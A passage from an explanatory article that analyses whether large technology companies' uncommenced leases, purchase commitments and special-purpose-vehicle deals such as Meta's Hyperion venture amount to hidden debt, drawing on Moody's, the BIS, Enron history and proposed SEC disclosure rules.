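| Yamada | Five hyperscalers | Uncommenced leases, purchases | Latest quarter before July 2026 | $1.65tn |
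| Leung, rebuilt | Five hyperscalers | Uncommenced leases, purchases | March to May 2026, but June 2025 for Microsoft's purchases | $1.651tn |
| Moody's, reported by Ma | Hyperscalers | Off-balance-sheet deals | Reported in July 2026 | $1.2tn |
| Leung, updated | Five hyperscalers | Uncommenced leases, purchases | As above, but June 2026 for Alphabet | $2.14tn |
| Morgan Stanley, reported by Axios | Five hyperscalers, Nvidia, Broadcom | Uncommenced leases (hyperscalers only), purchases | Reported in August 2026 | About $3tn |
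| Federal Reserve, reported by Lichtenberg | Five hyperscalers, Nvidia, Broadcom | Uncommenced leases, take-or-pay contracts, guarantees | June 2026 | More than $3tn |
| Nikkei's second count | Five hyperscalers | Off-balance-sheet commitments | Reported in November 2026 | About $3.2tn |

Leases are easier to follow over time than the full totals because several of the counts give a separate lease figure for the same five companies. That figure was $662 billion at the end of 2025, $821 billion in Leung's reconstruction, and $1.1 trillion in Morgan Stanley's August count. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) reports about $1.304 trillion by late November. Promised rent had nearly doubled in less than a year, and changes in how the companies count their purchases did not contribute to the increase.

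## Is it debt?

People on both sides of the dispute over Nikkei's figure use "debt" in different senses. In the narrow sense, a debt is a borrowing. Leung defines borrowings as bonds, notes, loans and similar claims for which a company has already received cash or another financial asset, and on which it owes principal and usually interest. In the wider sense, a debt is any obligation that burdens a company as a bond does, however its accountants classify it.

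Liabilities include more than borrowings. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, defines a liability as a present obligation to transfer an economic benefit. A company's promise to pay for something it has not yet received is generally neither a borrowing nor a liability.

The same order can be each of these at different times. Suppose a company orders $100 million of servers in January for delivery in June. Until June it has only a purchase commitment. When the servers arrive with a bill due in August, it has a $100 million liability. If it pays the bill from cash, the liability disappears. If it sells a bond to raise the money, it has $100 million of borrowings, the only stage that counts as debt in the narrow sense.

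By that definition, none of the $1.65 trillion was debt in July 2026. The argument for calling it debt relies on the wider sense and on three premises: the commitments are binding, the companies cannot reduce them when business is bad, and breaking them would hurt a company about as much as defaulting on a bond. If all three are true, anyone judging whether a company can pay its bills should treat the commitments as debt. The premises are closer to the truth for leases than for most purchase orders.

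### How a lease resembles a loan

The US rule on leases is ASC 842, a chapter of FASB's rulebook that public companies had to adopt by 2019. Before then, tenants kept most ordinary leases off their balance sheets. Now, when almost any lease longer than a year begins, the tenant has to record it as a discounted liability and a matching asset, as Marlow Bread did with its shop.

The tenant counts the payments for the period it has committed to, and includes a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew. It usually discounts these payments at the rate it would pay on a secured loan of similar length.

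Take a 15-year lease on a data centre at $1 billion a year, with the rent due at the end of each year. The payments total $15 billion. At a rate of 5%, their value in billions of dollars on the day the lease begins is

1/1.05 + 1/1.05² + … + 1/1.05¹⁵ ≈ 10.4.

If the building will not be ready for another two years, the lease is worth less today, because every payment is two years further away:

10.4/1.05² ≈ 9.4.

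| Measure of the same lease | Amount |
|---|---|
| All the rent, undiscounted, as in the notes | $15.0bn |
| Liability on the day the lease begins | $10.4bn |
| Present value two years before it begins | $9.4bn |
| Liability on the balance sheet two years before it begins | none |

The difference between $15 billion and $10.4 billion is, in effect, interest. A company that borrowed $10.4 billion at 5% and repaid it in 15 equal yearly instalments would also pay $1 billion a year. In the first year of the lease, about $520 million of the rent covers interest and the other $480 million reduces the liability, to about $9.9 billion. The best reason for treating a lease as debt once it has begun is that the tenant uses an expensive building and pays for it over time, as it would if it had bought the building with a loan.

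It is also a reason not to compare undiscounted rent with bonds. If the company instead sold a 15-year bond for $10.4 billion at 5%, repaying the principal at the end, its payments would total about $18 billion. The balance sheet would still show about $10.4 billion, because companies do not record future interest as debt.

The size of the discount is disputed. *Big Tech Off-Balance Sheet Concerns*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, quotes a calculation by the accounting writer Olga Usvyatsky. She noted that the leases already on the companies' books are worth about 20% less than their undiscounted payments. The same discount would reduce the $904 billion of uncommenced leases that the Wall Street Journal counted at large technology companies to a liability of about $723 billion. Usvyatsky offered this figure only as an illustration, and MBI Deep Dives argues that it is too high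 because many of the older leases have few years left, while many new ones will start in 2028 or 2029 and run for 15 to 20 years. The example above, where the discount is 31% on the opening day, supports this objection. At that rate, the $904 billion would become about $626 billion.

### Can the companies back out?

A lease binds the tenant long before the building exists. *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a note from Alphabet's accounts for the third quarter of 2025, which lists leases due to start between 2025 and 2031 with "noncancelable lease terms between one and 25 years". If the landlord never finishes the data centre, the tenant will generally owe no rent. A company that has sold a bond must still repay it, because the investors have already handed over their money.

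Purchase commitments vary much more, and some are almost as rigid as a lease. Alphabet's energy contracts last from two to 26 years, with obligations through 2054, according to the filing that MBI Deep Dives quotes. Most are take-or-pay contracts, and Alphabet must pay what it calls "substantive termination fees" to end one early. The rating agency S&P evidently considers such contracts similar to debt. Nangle (2026) reports that S&P adds power purchase agreements to debt and lease commitments when it compares what the companies owe with their earnings (*Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?*, Financial Times).

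Other purchase contracts are looser. If a company orders $1 billion of equipment and can cancel for a 20% fee, it is firmly committed to only $200 million. Similarly, if a contract lets a company buy up to 100,000 chips but requires it to take only 60,000, the other 40,000 are optional. According to Leung, the amounts in the filings include minimum cancellation fees in some cases and open purchase orders in others, so the same amount can be a firmer commitment in one company's notes than in another's.

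The two sides can also renegotiate. Axios points out that this is possible in theory for the commitments in Morgan Stanley's count, and that the companies may not spend all the money. But renegotiation is probably easiest while chips and data centres are scarce, because a supplier can release one customer and sell to another. If demand for AI collapsed, the companies would have more need to renegotiate, but the supplier would have few other buyers and good reason to enforce the contract.

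Suppliers and data centre developers also borrow against these contracts, according to Morgan Stanley analysts quoted by Axios. A developer that agreed to halve the rent might be unable to repay its own lenders. This makes a lease harder to renegotiate than a contract that affects only the two parties, though still easier than a bond. Under US law, except in bankruptcy, a company generally cannot reduce the principal or interest on a publicly sold bond without the consent of each investor affected.

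### What breaking a promise would cost

If a company misses a bond payment, investors can usually demand the full principal at once, and clauses in its other loans often let those lenders do the same. A tenant that stops paying rent does not automatically set off these demands. But a landlord can sue a solvent tenant for what it promised in the lease, and a technology company that abandoned a large data centre lease would also alarm its bondholders. The third premise is roughly right about leases for a company that is still in business.

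Bankruptcy law separates leases from bonds more sharply. Bondholders can claim the full principal, but Section 502(b)(6) of the US Bankruptcy Code limits a landlord's claim for future rent to one year's rent or 15% of what remains, whichever is greater, up to a maximum of three years' rent. In the example of the 15-year lease, a landlord whose tenant went bankrupt on the first day could claim $2.25 billion of the $15 billion. This limit makes a lease a weaker claim than a bond in bankruptcy, though it matters little today because none of the five companies is close to bankruptcy.

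Breaking a purchase order usually costs the buyer less than the full price of the order. Nearly every US state has adopted a version of the Uniform Commercial Code's rules on the sale of goods. Under those rules, a supplier whose customer refuses a delivery can generally claim the difference between the contract price and the market price, or in some cases its lost profit. If a company refused $1 billion of servers that the supplier could sell elsewhere for $800 million, the damages would be about $200 million plus the supplier's extra costs. The damages can approach the full price when nobody else wants the goods, as with equipment made to one company's design. A contract can also set stricter terms, and the buyer might lose its place in the queue for later chips.

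If both sides honor the contract, the company records what it buys as an asset or an expense. Servers become equipment, and the company spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them. Electricity is an expense as the company uses it, and headset parts become inventory. In each case the company pays the supplier, often within weeks, and is left with no liability lasting anywhere near 15 years.

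The payment can still lead to borrowing. At the end of June, $200.7 billion of Alphabet's purchase commitments were short-term, and S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts that all six hyperscalers it covers will spend more cash than they bring in during both 2026 and 2027. They will therefore have to pay for some deliveries with savings or money from investors. Purchase commitments help predict how much the companies will borrow, but adding this year's commitments to the bonds that later pay for them counts the same servers twice.

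### Moody's case for counting leases

In February 2026, five months before Nikkei's article, Moody's published *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*, in which its accounting analysts David Gonzales and Alastair Drake added up the future lease payments of the same five companies. The undiscounted total was $969 billion, of which about $307 billion was for leases that had already begun and $662 billion was for leases that had not. A year earlier, payments due on leases that had not yet begun totaled $231 billion.

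Moody's includes leases in adjusted debt, a measure it uses to compare companies that rent with companies that borrow and buy. It also treats the rent as interest expense. The $662 billion equaled 113% of the five companies' adjusted debt, which implies that this debt was about $586 billion. According to an endnote, the eventual addition is likely to be a lower percentage because the $662 billion is undiscounted. If discounting reduced every lease by the same proportion as in the 15-year example, the addition would be about 78% of adjusted debt, spread over several years.

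The Moody's report says the uncommenced leases will enter adjusted debt only "when commenced", which is also when they reach the balance sheet. Gonzales, who agrees with Leung on this timing, told Fortune that the companies had not avoided a liability through clever structuring. He said the $662 billion was "yet to be on the balance sheet" because the companies "have not yet received the services".

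The analysts also saw a disadvantage in leasing data centres instead of borrowing to own them. A company cannot sell a leased data centre or use it as security for a loan, so heavy leasing leaves it less room to adjust if the AI industry changes quickly.

Their main worry was that the recorded liability would be too small even after the leases began. US data centre leases used to run for 10 to 15 years. Some newer ones have much shorter first terms because the chips and other key equipment last only four to six years, and a company that renews will probably have to replace them too. Landlords would struggle to finance a specialised building on a four-year lease, so the tenant often gives them a residual value guarantee.

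Moody's uses Meta's Louisiana campus as its example. Meta has committed about $12.3 billion in rent for the first four years, starting in 2029, and can renew for up to 20 years in total. If Meta leaves early, its guarantee may require it to cover the shortfall if the buildings are worth less than a threshold that starts at about $28 billion and declines over time.

Moody's interprets the accounting rules to mean that a tenant counts the rent from a renewal only if the renewal is more than 70% likely. The guarantee goes on the balance sheet only if a payment is "probable". If Meta had a 60% chance of renewing and a 40% chance of leaving, it would record neither the later rent nor the guarantee, even though it must either renew or leave. Leaving would cost nothing extra if the buildings had kept their value, but renewing would always mean more rent. At the end of 2025, Meta reported that payments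 under the guarantee were not probable and recorded no liability for them.

If Meta paid the same rent every year, the four-year commitment would be worth about $11 billion on the opening day at a 5% discount rate, and the full 20 years would be worth about $38 billion. Meta's actual liability will depend on its rents, its borrowing rate and how likely renewal looks on that day. Moody's said it might add its own amount to Meta's debt to account for the renewals, the guarantee or both.

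S&P disagreed, according to *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026), an article in the capital markets magazine IFR. It added nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee because an outside appraisal had valued the campus well above the guaranteed amount. S&P reached this view while working for the entity that borrowed the money to build the campus, and it said it might change its treatment later. Its reasoning depends on the campus keeping its value if Meta leaves. Meta is most likely to leave if demand for AI computing is weak, which is also when a data centre would be hardest to let to anyone else. Moody's has the better argument here, because a valuation made in a boom is poor evidence of what the campus would be worth in a slump.

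According to Ma, Moody's in July called $1.2 trillion of off-balance-sheet deals "debt-equivalent", including more than $820 billion for unfinished data centres. A fuller account, Zhitongcaijing's *Moody's warns of AI investment frenzy impacting tech giants' financial soundness*, describes the $1.2 trillion as total data centre lease commitments. If that is right, the remaining $380 billion or so is probably for centres already in use, and the companies should have most of it on their balance sheets at its discounted value. Ma's term "off-balance-sheet" would then apply only to the $820 billion.

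The July report also covered a sixth company, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. The rise from $662 billion to $820 billion therefore overstates the growth at the original five by the amount of CoreWeave's commitments. Zhitongcaijing puts the six companies' direct debt at about $460 billion. Moody's kept that debt separate from the lease commitments, although it called the commitments equivalent to debt.

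By September Moody's was also counting purchase commitments, and it put the five companies' off-balance-sheet obligations at about $2.8 trillion, up from $350 billion in 2023, according to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026). The total included more than $1 trillion in leases that had not yet started, $1.57 trillion in purchase commitments and $137 billion in guarantees. Gonzales and Drake were as interested in the speed of the increase as in its size. They also cautioned that the companies would not pay all of it, so the $2.8 trillion is a poor measure of debt even by Moody's broad standard.

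### How much of the total is debt-like

Leung's position is closer to Moody's than the title of the fact-check suggests. Leung accepts that "some commitments are economically debt-like" but objects to calling all of them debt. The objection is sound, because Nikkei's total does not separate a 20-year lease from an order for next month's servers.

Moody's is right that counting only borrowings understates the companies' debt. Leung counted $430 billion of borrowings in the spring of 2026, while Moody's put adjusted debt at about $586 billion at the end of 2025, before several of 2026's large bond sales. Much of the difference is presumably leases that had already begun. An investor who looked only at bonds and loans would miss the rent that the companies must pay every year for buildings they already occupy.

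In August another rating agency, KBRA (2026), recommended analysing fixed and debt-like obligations, operating and capacity commitments, and contingent support separately. It had counted about $3.2 trillion of commitments at seven companies, including the maximum they might pay under guarantees, and concluded that these were "not economically uniform". Contingent support means promises to pay only if something goes wrong, such as another company failing to pay its rent. It is a small part of the total. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the Federal Reserve's similar count from company filings and found $115 billion of guarantees in $3.18 trillion, or about 4%.

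Under this approach, the uncommenced leases, discounted at 5%, would add roughly $520 billion to the companies' liabilities, a little under a third of Nikkei's $1.65 trillion. Long take-or-pay contracts for power would raise the share, as would the renewals and guarantees that worry Moody's, but the filings do not give enough detail to say by how much. Yamada also called the commitments "future debt", which is a fair description of the leases, but most of the server and chip orders will become debt only if the companies borrow to pay for them.

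## Is it hidden? Footnotes, special purpose vehicles and the Enron comparison

"Hidden", like "debt", can mean several things. A company can conceal an obligation by leaving it out of its reports or describing it falsely. It can disclose the obligation in the notes without recording it on the balance sheet. Or it can disclose an amount with too little detail for investors to judge the risk.

Suppose Marlow Bread asks a bank for a loan just after it signs contracts for the second shop and the oven. If it never mentions the contracts, it has concealed them. If it reports the $280,000 of commitments in its notes, they are disclosed but not recorded on its balance sheet. If the notes do not explain when the rent starts or what leaving early would cost, the commitments are also hard to assess.

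Very little of Nikkei's $1.65 trillion can have been concealed, because Leung rebuilt almost exactly the same total from public filings within two days of the English article. Leung prefers the label "disclosed but unrecognized future commitments", which fits the whole amount. It is harder to tell whether investors can assess those commitments, and Meta's report for the first quarter of 2026 is a good test case.

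### What Meta tells its investors

Meta's balance sheet, on page 6 of the report, shows total liabilities of $151.6 billion at the end of March. A line below that total, labelled "Commitments and contingencies", has no amount beside it. The amounts are 13 pages later, in Note 8, and come to 2.8 times the total liabilities, which fits Nikkei's "nearly triple".

Meta discloses the entire $420.55 billion in two paragraphs of Note 8. One gives the amount for "operating and finance leases that have not yet commenced", which cover data centres, network infrastructure and colocations (space in data centres that other companies run). The other gives the amount for purchases, which Meta calls "non-cancelable contractual commitments". The wording is plain, and the amounts are hard to miss for anyone who reaches the page.

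The timing is much less clear. Meta gives a range of dates for the leases but no schedule of rent by year. For the purchases, it gives yearly amounts only through 2027. The other $147.8 billion, about 62% of the purchases, has no dates.

Investors used to get more help with this from a table of contractual obligations, which the SEC began requiring in annual reports in 2003. The table sorted payments into those due within one year, in one to three years, in three to five years and after five years. The SEC dropped the requirement in 2020, arguing that much of the table repeated information elsewhere in the reports. Companies still have to discuss their material cash needs, but they can choose the format.

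Meta does not name the landlords or suppliers in Note 8 either, or give the number of contracts. A reader cannot tell whether Meta depends on one cloud provider or several, or whether its landlords have borrowed heavily to build. Meta says it has put $5 billion into restricted funds under one purchase agreement, but does not name the supplier.

Meta also leaves out the exit terms. Suppliers sometimes accept a payment to end even a "non-cancelable" contract, but Meta does not estimate what that would cost. It gives no amount for its agreements to buy renewable energy, which last up to 25 years, because they have no minimum volume.

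Yamada's complaint about retail investors is therefore valid, and it applies to professionals too. Anyone who knows to read the notes can find the total in minutes, but even an expert could not tell from Note 8 how much Meta would have to pay in a year when demand for AI collapsed.

Meta discloses its largest guarantee in Note 5, which covers investments in private companies, rather than in Note 8. There, Meta describes "a data center campus in Louisiana" without naming Hyperion or Blue Owl.

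### How the Hyperion deal works

Meta had already started building the campus when it made the deal with Blue Owl. In its announcement, Meta (2025) described most of the steps:

1. In October 2025, Meta put the land and unfinished buildings into a joint venture.
2. Funds managed by Blue Owl contributed about $7 billion in cash and took 80% of the venture. Meta kept 20% and received a one-time payment of about $3 billion from the venture.
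3. Blue Owl raised part of its money by selling debt privately to the fund manager PIMCO and other bond investors.
4. The venture is paying for the construction, and Meta manages the work.
5. Meta will rent the whole campus once it is finished, on renewable four-year leases.
6. Meta's guarantee of the campus's value covers the first 16 years of operations.

News outlets have used the $27 billion figure for two separate amounts. One is the cost of the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections, which the partners share in proportion to their stakes. The other, reported by The Next Web, is the vehicle's debt. Blue Owl's 80% share of the cost is about $21.6 billion, so the debt must also pay for something else, most likely including interest before Meta's rent begins.

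The guarantee was essential to raising the money. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025), the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders. Without it, lenders would have had to rely on a tenant that could leave after four years and on buildings that few other companies could fill.

The guarantee leaves Meta with much of an owner's risk of loss but only a fifth of an owner's gain. Suppose the guaranteed value has fallen from about $28 billion to $25 billion by the time Meta leaves, and the campus is then worth $15 billion. Meta would owe the venture $10 billion, the same amount it would have lost if it had owned a campus valued at $25 billion and sold it for $15 billion. If the campus were instead worth $30 billion, Meta would owe nothing, but Blue Owl's funds would get most of the benefit because they own 80% of the venture.

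In Note 5, Meta puts its maximum exposure to loss from the venture at $45.99 billion. Meta lists the parts of that total but gives no amount for future funding, so the table's figure for future funding is the total minus the other parts.

| Part of Meta's maximum exposure | Amount at 31 March 2026 | In Nikkei's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Value of its stake so far | $2.37bn | No |
| Rent for the first lease terms | $12.31bn | Almost certainly |
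| Future funding for construction | About $3.3bn | Unclear |
| Highest possible guarantee payment | About $28bn | No |
| Total | $45.99bn | |

Meta would lose the full amount only in the worst case, and part of it is rent for buildings it would use. But the disclosure is useful because it combines the lease and the guarantee in one figure. Meta publishes no combined figure for the rest of its $182.88 billion of uncommenced leases.

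### Who has to consolidate the vehicle?

When a company consolidates another entity, it adds all of that entity's assets and debts to its own balance sheet. A company normally consolidates a business when it owns most of the voting shares. That test works badly for special purpose vehicles, because contracts often matter more than votes in running them.

US accounting rules therefore have a separate test for a "variable interest entity". This is, roughly, an entity whose owners have put in too little equity to support it alone, or lack an owner's usual powers and risks. A company must consolidate such an entity if it meets both of these conditions:

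- It has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance.
- It must absorb losses, or has a right to benefits, that could be significant to the entity.

Meta almost certainly meets the condition about losses and benefits, since it owns a fifth of the venture and guarantees the value of the campus. The accounting therefore depends on which party has power over the venture.

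Meta provides construction, administrative and property management services to the venture, but it says the decisions that matter most are about "remarketing the data center campus", which means finding future tenants or selling the buildings. Meta does not control those decisions, so it concluded that it does not have to consolidate the venture. It acknowledges that this conclusion took "significant judgment".

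The reasoning is somewhat persuasive. Once the campus is built, its value over several decades depends heavily on who rents it and at what price. Managing a building for someone else is also different from deciding what to do with it.

Meta's auditor, EY, listed the question as a key audit matter in the company's annual report, according to *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026). The article calls this a warning, which is too strong. Auditors list issues this way when they required especially difficult judgment, and the listing does not mean EY disagreed with Meta. The article also objects that Meta knows how to run data centres, while Blue Owl is an investment company.

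A deeper problem is that the venture needs a new tenant only if Meta leaves, so Meta's choice about renewing may affect it more than anything Blue Owl does. Meta could reply that every tenant decides whether to renew, and that this does not give the tenant power over its landlord's business. That argument would be convincing for an ordinary tenant, but it is less so for one that started the project, manages the construction, owns a fifth of the venture and guarantees the value of the buildings.

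Meta's judgments are also hard to reconcile. It treats finding new tenants as the most important activity, which implies a real chance that it will leave. It also considers a payment under the guarantee improbable, which implies that it will stay or that the campus will hold its value. Both judgments can be right if Meta might leave but another company would readily pay a good rent. But if the campus is that easy to lease, Blue Owl's skill in finding tenants should matter less.

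The accounting treatment of this very large project depends on a close judgment about one activity, though none of this proves that Meta broke the rules. The $27 billion of debt equals about 46% of Meta's own long-term debt at the end of March, so the treatment matters to anyone comparing Meta with a company that borrows directly.

The arrangement also adds roughly $6.5 billion in financing costs, according to City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount*. Spread evenly over 20 years, that would be $325 million a year. Meta says the short leases give it "long-term strategic flexibility", but the guarantee makes that flexibility least valuable after a fall in demand for data centres, when Meta would most want it. Keeping the debt off its balance sheet was probably a large part of why Meta paid the extra cost.

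Meta has since made a similar arrangement with the asset manager BlackRock. The two companies announced a joint venture to develop and own a campus in El Paso, Texas, with Meta investing more than $10 billion (Verdict, 2026).

### How much vehicle debt is in the $1.65 trillion?

Nikkei's total probably includes none of the vehicles' own borrowing. Nikkei counted what the technology companies had promised to pay, including rent to vehicles that own data centres. The vehicles use that rent to repay their lenders, so adding their debt to the companies' rent would count much of the same money twice.

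Hyperion contributes about $12.3 billion in rent to the total, which is less than 1% and would remain so even if Meta's future funding for the venture were counted. Nikkei's method includes only about a quarter to a third of Meta's maximum exposure to Hyperion, mainly because it leaves out the guarantee. The campus is an unusual case in which the total understates the risk.

In December 2025, the Financial Times counted about $120 billion of borrowing through special purpose vehicles at Oracle, Meta, xAI and CoreWeave, according to Asia Business Daily's *Four Big Tech Firms Conceal $120 Billion in AI Investment Debt*. Only Oracle, with $66 billion, and Meta, with $30 billion, are among Nikkei's five companies. Their combined $96 billion would equal about 6% of Nikkei's total, even if Nikkei had included it. The vehicles may have borrowed much more by July 2026, but the gap is too large for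 them to account for most of the $1.65 trillion, as The Next Web implied.

The Next Web also wrote that Alphabet and Microsoft "keep their vehicles off-book too". The Financial Times had found that Google, Microsoft and Amazon were paying for data centres with their own cash or direct borrowing. All three had large lease commitments, but leases do not require a special purpose vehicle.

Oracle's vehicles also work differently from Meta's. Oracle rents data centres from vehicles it set up with developers such as Crusoe and Vantage. Asia Business Daily reports that if a vehicle defaults, its creditors can claim the site and equipment but cannot make Oracle repay the debt. Oracle would still owe rent under its leases. Investors need the terms of each deal to understand the risk, and a total for all five companies does not include them.

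### How Hyperion compares with Enron

Enron, which traded gas and electricity, used hundreds of special purpose vehicles. Some had ordinary business purposes, but the ones that made Enron notorious differ from Hyperion in most respects.

| Feature | Enron's most notorious vehicles | Hyperion |
|---|---|---|
| What they held | Energy investments and, in some cases, mainly Enron's own shares | A data centre campus under construction |
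| Who controlled them | Often partnerships run by Enron's finance chief or one of his staff | Blue Owl's funds own 80%, while Meta manages construction and the property |
| What investors learned | Vague notes that left out key terms | The ownership, initial rent, guarantee and maximum exposure |
| Who bore the losses | Largely Enron, through its shares and secret promises | Meta, up to a published limit, and the venture's investors |
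| Accounting | Broke the rules of the time | Follows Meta's reading of the current rules |

Enron's worst special purpose vehicles, the Raptors, were set up to keep losses out of its accounts. Under contracts with Enron, the Raptors would pay it if certain risky investments it had made fell in value. But the Raptors' main assets were Enron shares and rights to Enron shares, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. When its investments and its share price fell together, the Raptors could not pay. In 2002, a committee of Enron's board found that the Raptors had let the company overstate its earnings by almost $1 billion in just over a year.

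Enron hid debt in another vehicle, Chewco. Under the rules then, a company could leave a vehicle off its balance sheet if independent investors controlled it and supplied equity worth at least 3% of its assets. Chewco failed this test because Enron had secretly backed part of the supposedly outside money. When Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001, it added more than $600 million of debt to its 2000 balance sheet.

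Gil Luria's remark that Enron's crime was hiding its vehicles is mostly right, but Enron disclosed some of them in footnotes. It told investors that it did business with partnerships run by "a senior officer of Enron", but did not name Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, or explain how much he was earning from the deals. Fastow had also secretly promised that the partnerships would not lose money. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2004, and a jury convicted the former chief executive Jeffrey Skilling of fraud and conspiracy in 2006.

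The existence of a footnote on Hyperion proves little unless it contains the facts that would change an investor's mind. Meta's note is more informative than Enron's was, because it gives the size of the guarantee and the most Meta could lose. The best argument for the comparison is that both companies kept much of the risk of entities they left off their balance sheets. The comparison fails on fraud, which The Next Web did not allege against Meta despite its headline.

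The Next Web also wrote that "tightened rules and fuller disclosures" now make the structure legal. It was legal in 2001 too. The later reforms made it harder to misuse:

- The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' reports, with criminal penalties for knowingly false statements. It also told the SEC to require disclosure of material off-balance-sheet arrangements, which led to the table of obligations that the agency later dropped.
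- In 2003, FASB replaced the 3% rule for most such vehicles. A company now had to consolidate a vehicle if it would absorb most of the expected losses or receive most of the expected gains.
- Banks still kept large vehicles off their books before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009, FASB adopted the present test, which requires both power and a significant share of the losses or benefits.

The 2009 change helps Meta. Under the 2003 test, Meta's guarantee might have given it most of the venture's expected losses, which would have required it to consolidate Hyperion no matter who was in charge of finding tenants. Under the current test, a company can bear a large share of the losses without consolidating, as long as someone else makes the most important decisions.

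### The BIS note on "shadow borrowing"

The BIS published a short note on this kind of financing in its quarterly review on 16 March 2026, four months before Nikkei's article. Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov wrote the note, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026). Their views are not necessarily those of the BIS.

The three economists began with ordinary bonds, which were still the hyperscalers' main source of outside money. Insurance against default had become more expensive, especially for companies with lower credit ratings. They attributed the higher prices to the amount of new debt and to uncertainty about whether the projects would pay off.

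They then described a structure much like Hyperion's. Several investors provide equity to a vehicle, which borrows outside the public bond market to build or buy a data centre. The technology company usually owns a minority stake and signs a long lease or agrees to buy computing capacity or power. It may also provide guarantees. Most of the debt stays off the company's balance sheet. The lenders are private credit funds and other institutional investors, and they rely on the rent for repayment.

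BIS economists call these arrangements "shadow borrowing" because the obligations are "economically akin to debt". The term applies to Meta's lease and guarantee at Hyperion, but not to an ordinary order for servers, which involves no special purpose vehicle and no lender. Nikkei was right to cite the BIS economists' note as a warning about AI financing, but the note covers only part of what Nikkei counted as "hidden debt".

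The authors' main concern was that trouble at a data centre could spread. The vehicles tie technology companies to private credit funds and insurers, and banks provide the vehicles with funding lines, which are promises to lend when needed. The note names several ways in which a shock could travel:

- **Refinancing:** a vehicle may need a new loan before the rent has repaid the old one. If lenders refuse or charge much more, it could run into trouble even while its tenant pays on time.
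- **Private credit:** funds may lend eagerly in a boom and pull back in a slump, when the vehicles most need money.
- **Guarantees:** a fall in the value of data centres could force a technology company to pay out while its own AI business was also weak.

These mechanisms are plausible, and the Hyperion guarantee is a clear example of the last one. But the note contains no estimate of how much shadow borrowing there is or how large the losses could be, so it is better evidence of how a crisis might spread than of how likely one is.

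The Federal Reserve's November report found that the largest US banking groups had "close to $1 trillion of exposure" to large technology firms, data centre developers, AI vehicles, private credit vehicles and utilities, Lichtenberg reports. That figure covers far more than shadow borrowing, since it includes ordinary lending to technology companies and power suppliers. The Fed also found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders held the riskier layers of data centre debt. Michael Barr warned that opacity can make sell-offs worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

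Matt Britzman, an analyst at the investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, was less worried about secrecy. He told City AM that with such large public spending plans, "it's not like these companies are trying to hide their ambitions". He also thought the off-balance-sheet deals looked modest beside the companies' cash flow. Russ Mould of the investment platform AJ Bell cited an argument that bubbles feed on leverage, complexity and opacity, and said that more debt and complexity "mean more risk". The public spending plans count against the charge of concealment, but investors can't use them to find out which insurer or fund would take a loss.

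### Washington's response since July 2026

The SEC has paid attention to AI disclosures, though not specifically to Nikkei's finding. David Woodcock, its enforcement chief, told Reuters in October that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). He was mainly concerned with whether companies disclosed important information accurately. Reuters did not name any company or deal under examination. By focusing on accuracy, the SEC could catch a false footnote, but not one that is accurate but lacks detail.

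On 19 November, the Democratic senators Mark Warner and Angela Alsobrooks and the Republicans John Kennedy and Mike Rounds introduced a more direct proposal, the AUDIT AI Act. Faisal (2026) reports in *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals* that the bill would give the SEC 180 days to write new disclosure rules. Public companies outside the financial industry would have to identify their AI joint ventures, special purpose vehicles and other major financing arrangements in annual and quarterly reports.

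The SEC would decide the details, which could include each vehicle's debt, owners and main counterparties, and the company's commitments to it, according to IANS's *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026). Such a rule would fill some of the gaps in Meta's notes, especially the missing names, but it might not reveal exit terms unless the SEC asked for them. The bill would also order a study of whether financial reports adequately capture AI infrastructure, including assumptions about how long it remains useful.

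Former SEC commissioner Robert Jackson and former SEC chief accountant Paul Munter support the bill. Warner hopes to advance it after a separate AI safety bill, Faisal reports. There is little time, because the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If the bill hasn't passed by then, it lapses and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Even if the bill passed, its disclosure rules would not put Hyperion's debt on Meta's balance sheet. The debt would go there only if Meta reached a different judgment under the consolidation test or FASB changed the test.

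## How much was borrowed in 2026: where "nearly $500 billion" comes from

During 2026 the five companies were also borrowing in the ordinary way, by selling bonds. Business Today's August headline about big tech gave a figure of "nearly $500 billion". This matches a figure in Goldman Sachs' *How AI debt is reshaping the credit market* (2026), a podcast recorded on 3 August, six days before the article. But Goldman's figure covered everyone who borrowed for AI, and the hyperscalers made up only about 40% of it.

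### How the AI industry's borrowing became Big Tech's

The unrounded figure is $489 billion. It covers AI-related corporate bonds and loans worldwide, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt*, which puts Goldman's estimate for all of 2025 at $322 billion. In the podcast, Amanda Lynam, who leads Goldman's credit strategy research, put the hyperscalers' own share at $194 billion.

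The other $295 billion came from what Lynam called the "broader AI ecosystem". This includes developers that borrow to build a particular data centre and riskier companies that sell high-yield bonds or take out loans. Some of these borrowers could not raise the money without a large technology company as a tenant, but they owe the debt themselves and the tenant owes them rent.

The wrong label goes back at least to the evening of 22 July, when the Chinese financial site 中财网 published *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026). The headline says that "tech giants" had reached $489 billion, but the article attributes about 40% of that to cloud companies. The Global Treasurer's *What the $489B AI Debt Wave Means for Treasury Risk* (2026) has the same problem. It first says hyperscalers are driving issuance to $489 billion, then attributes nearly 40% of that to them.

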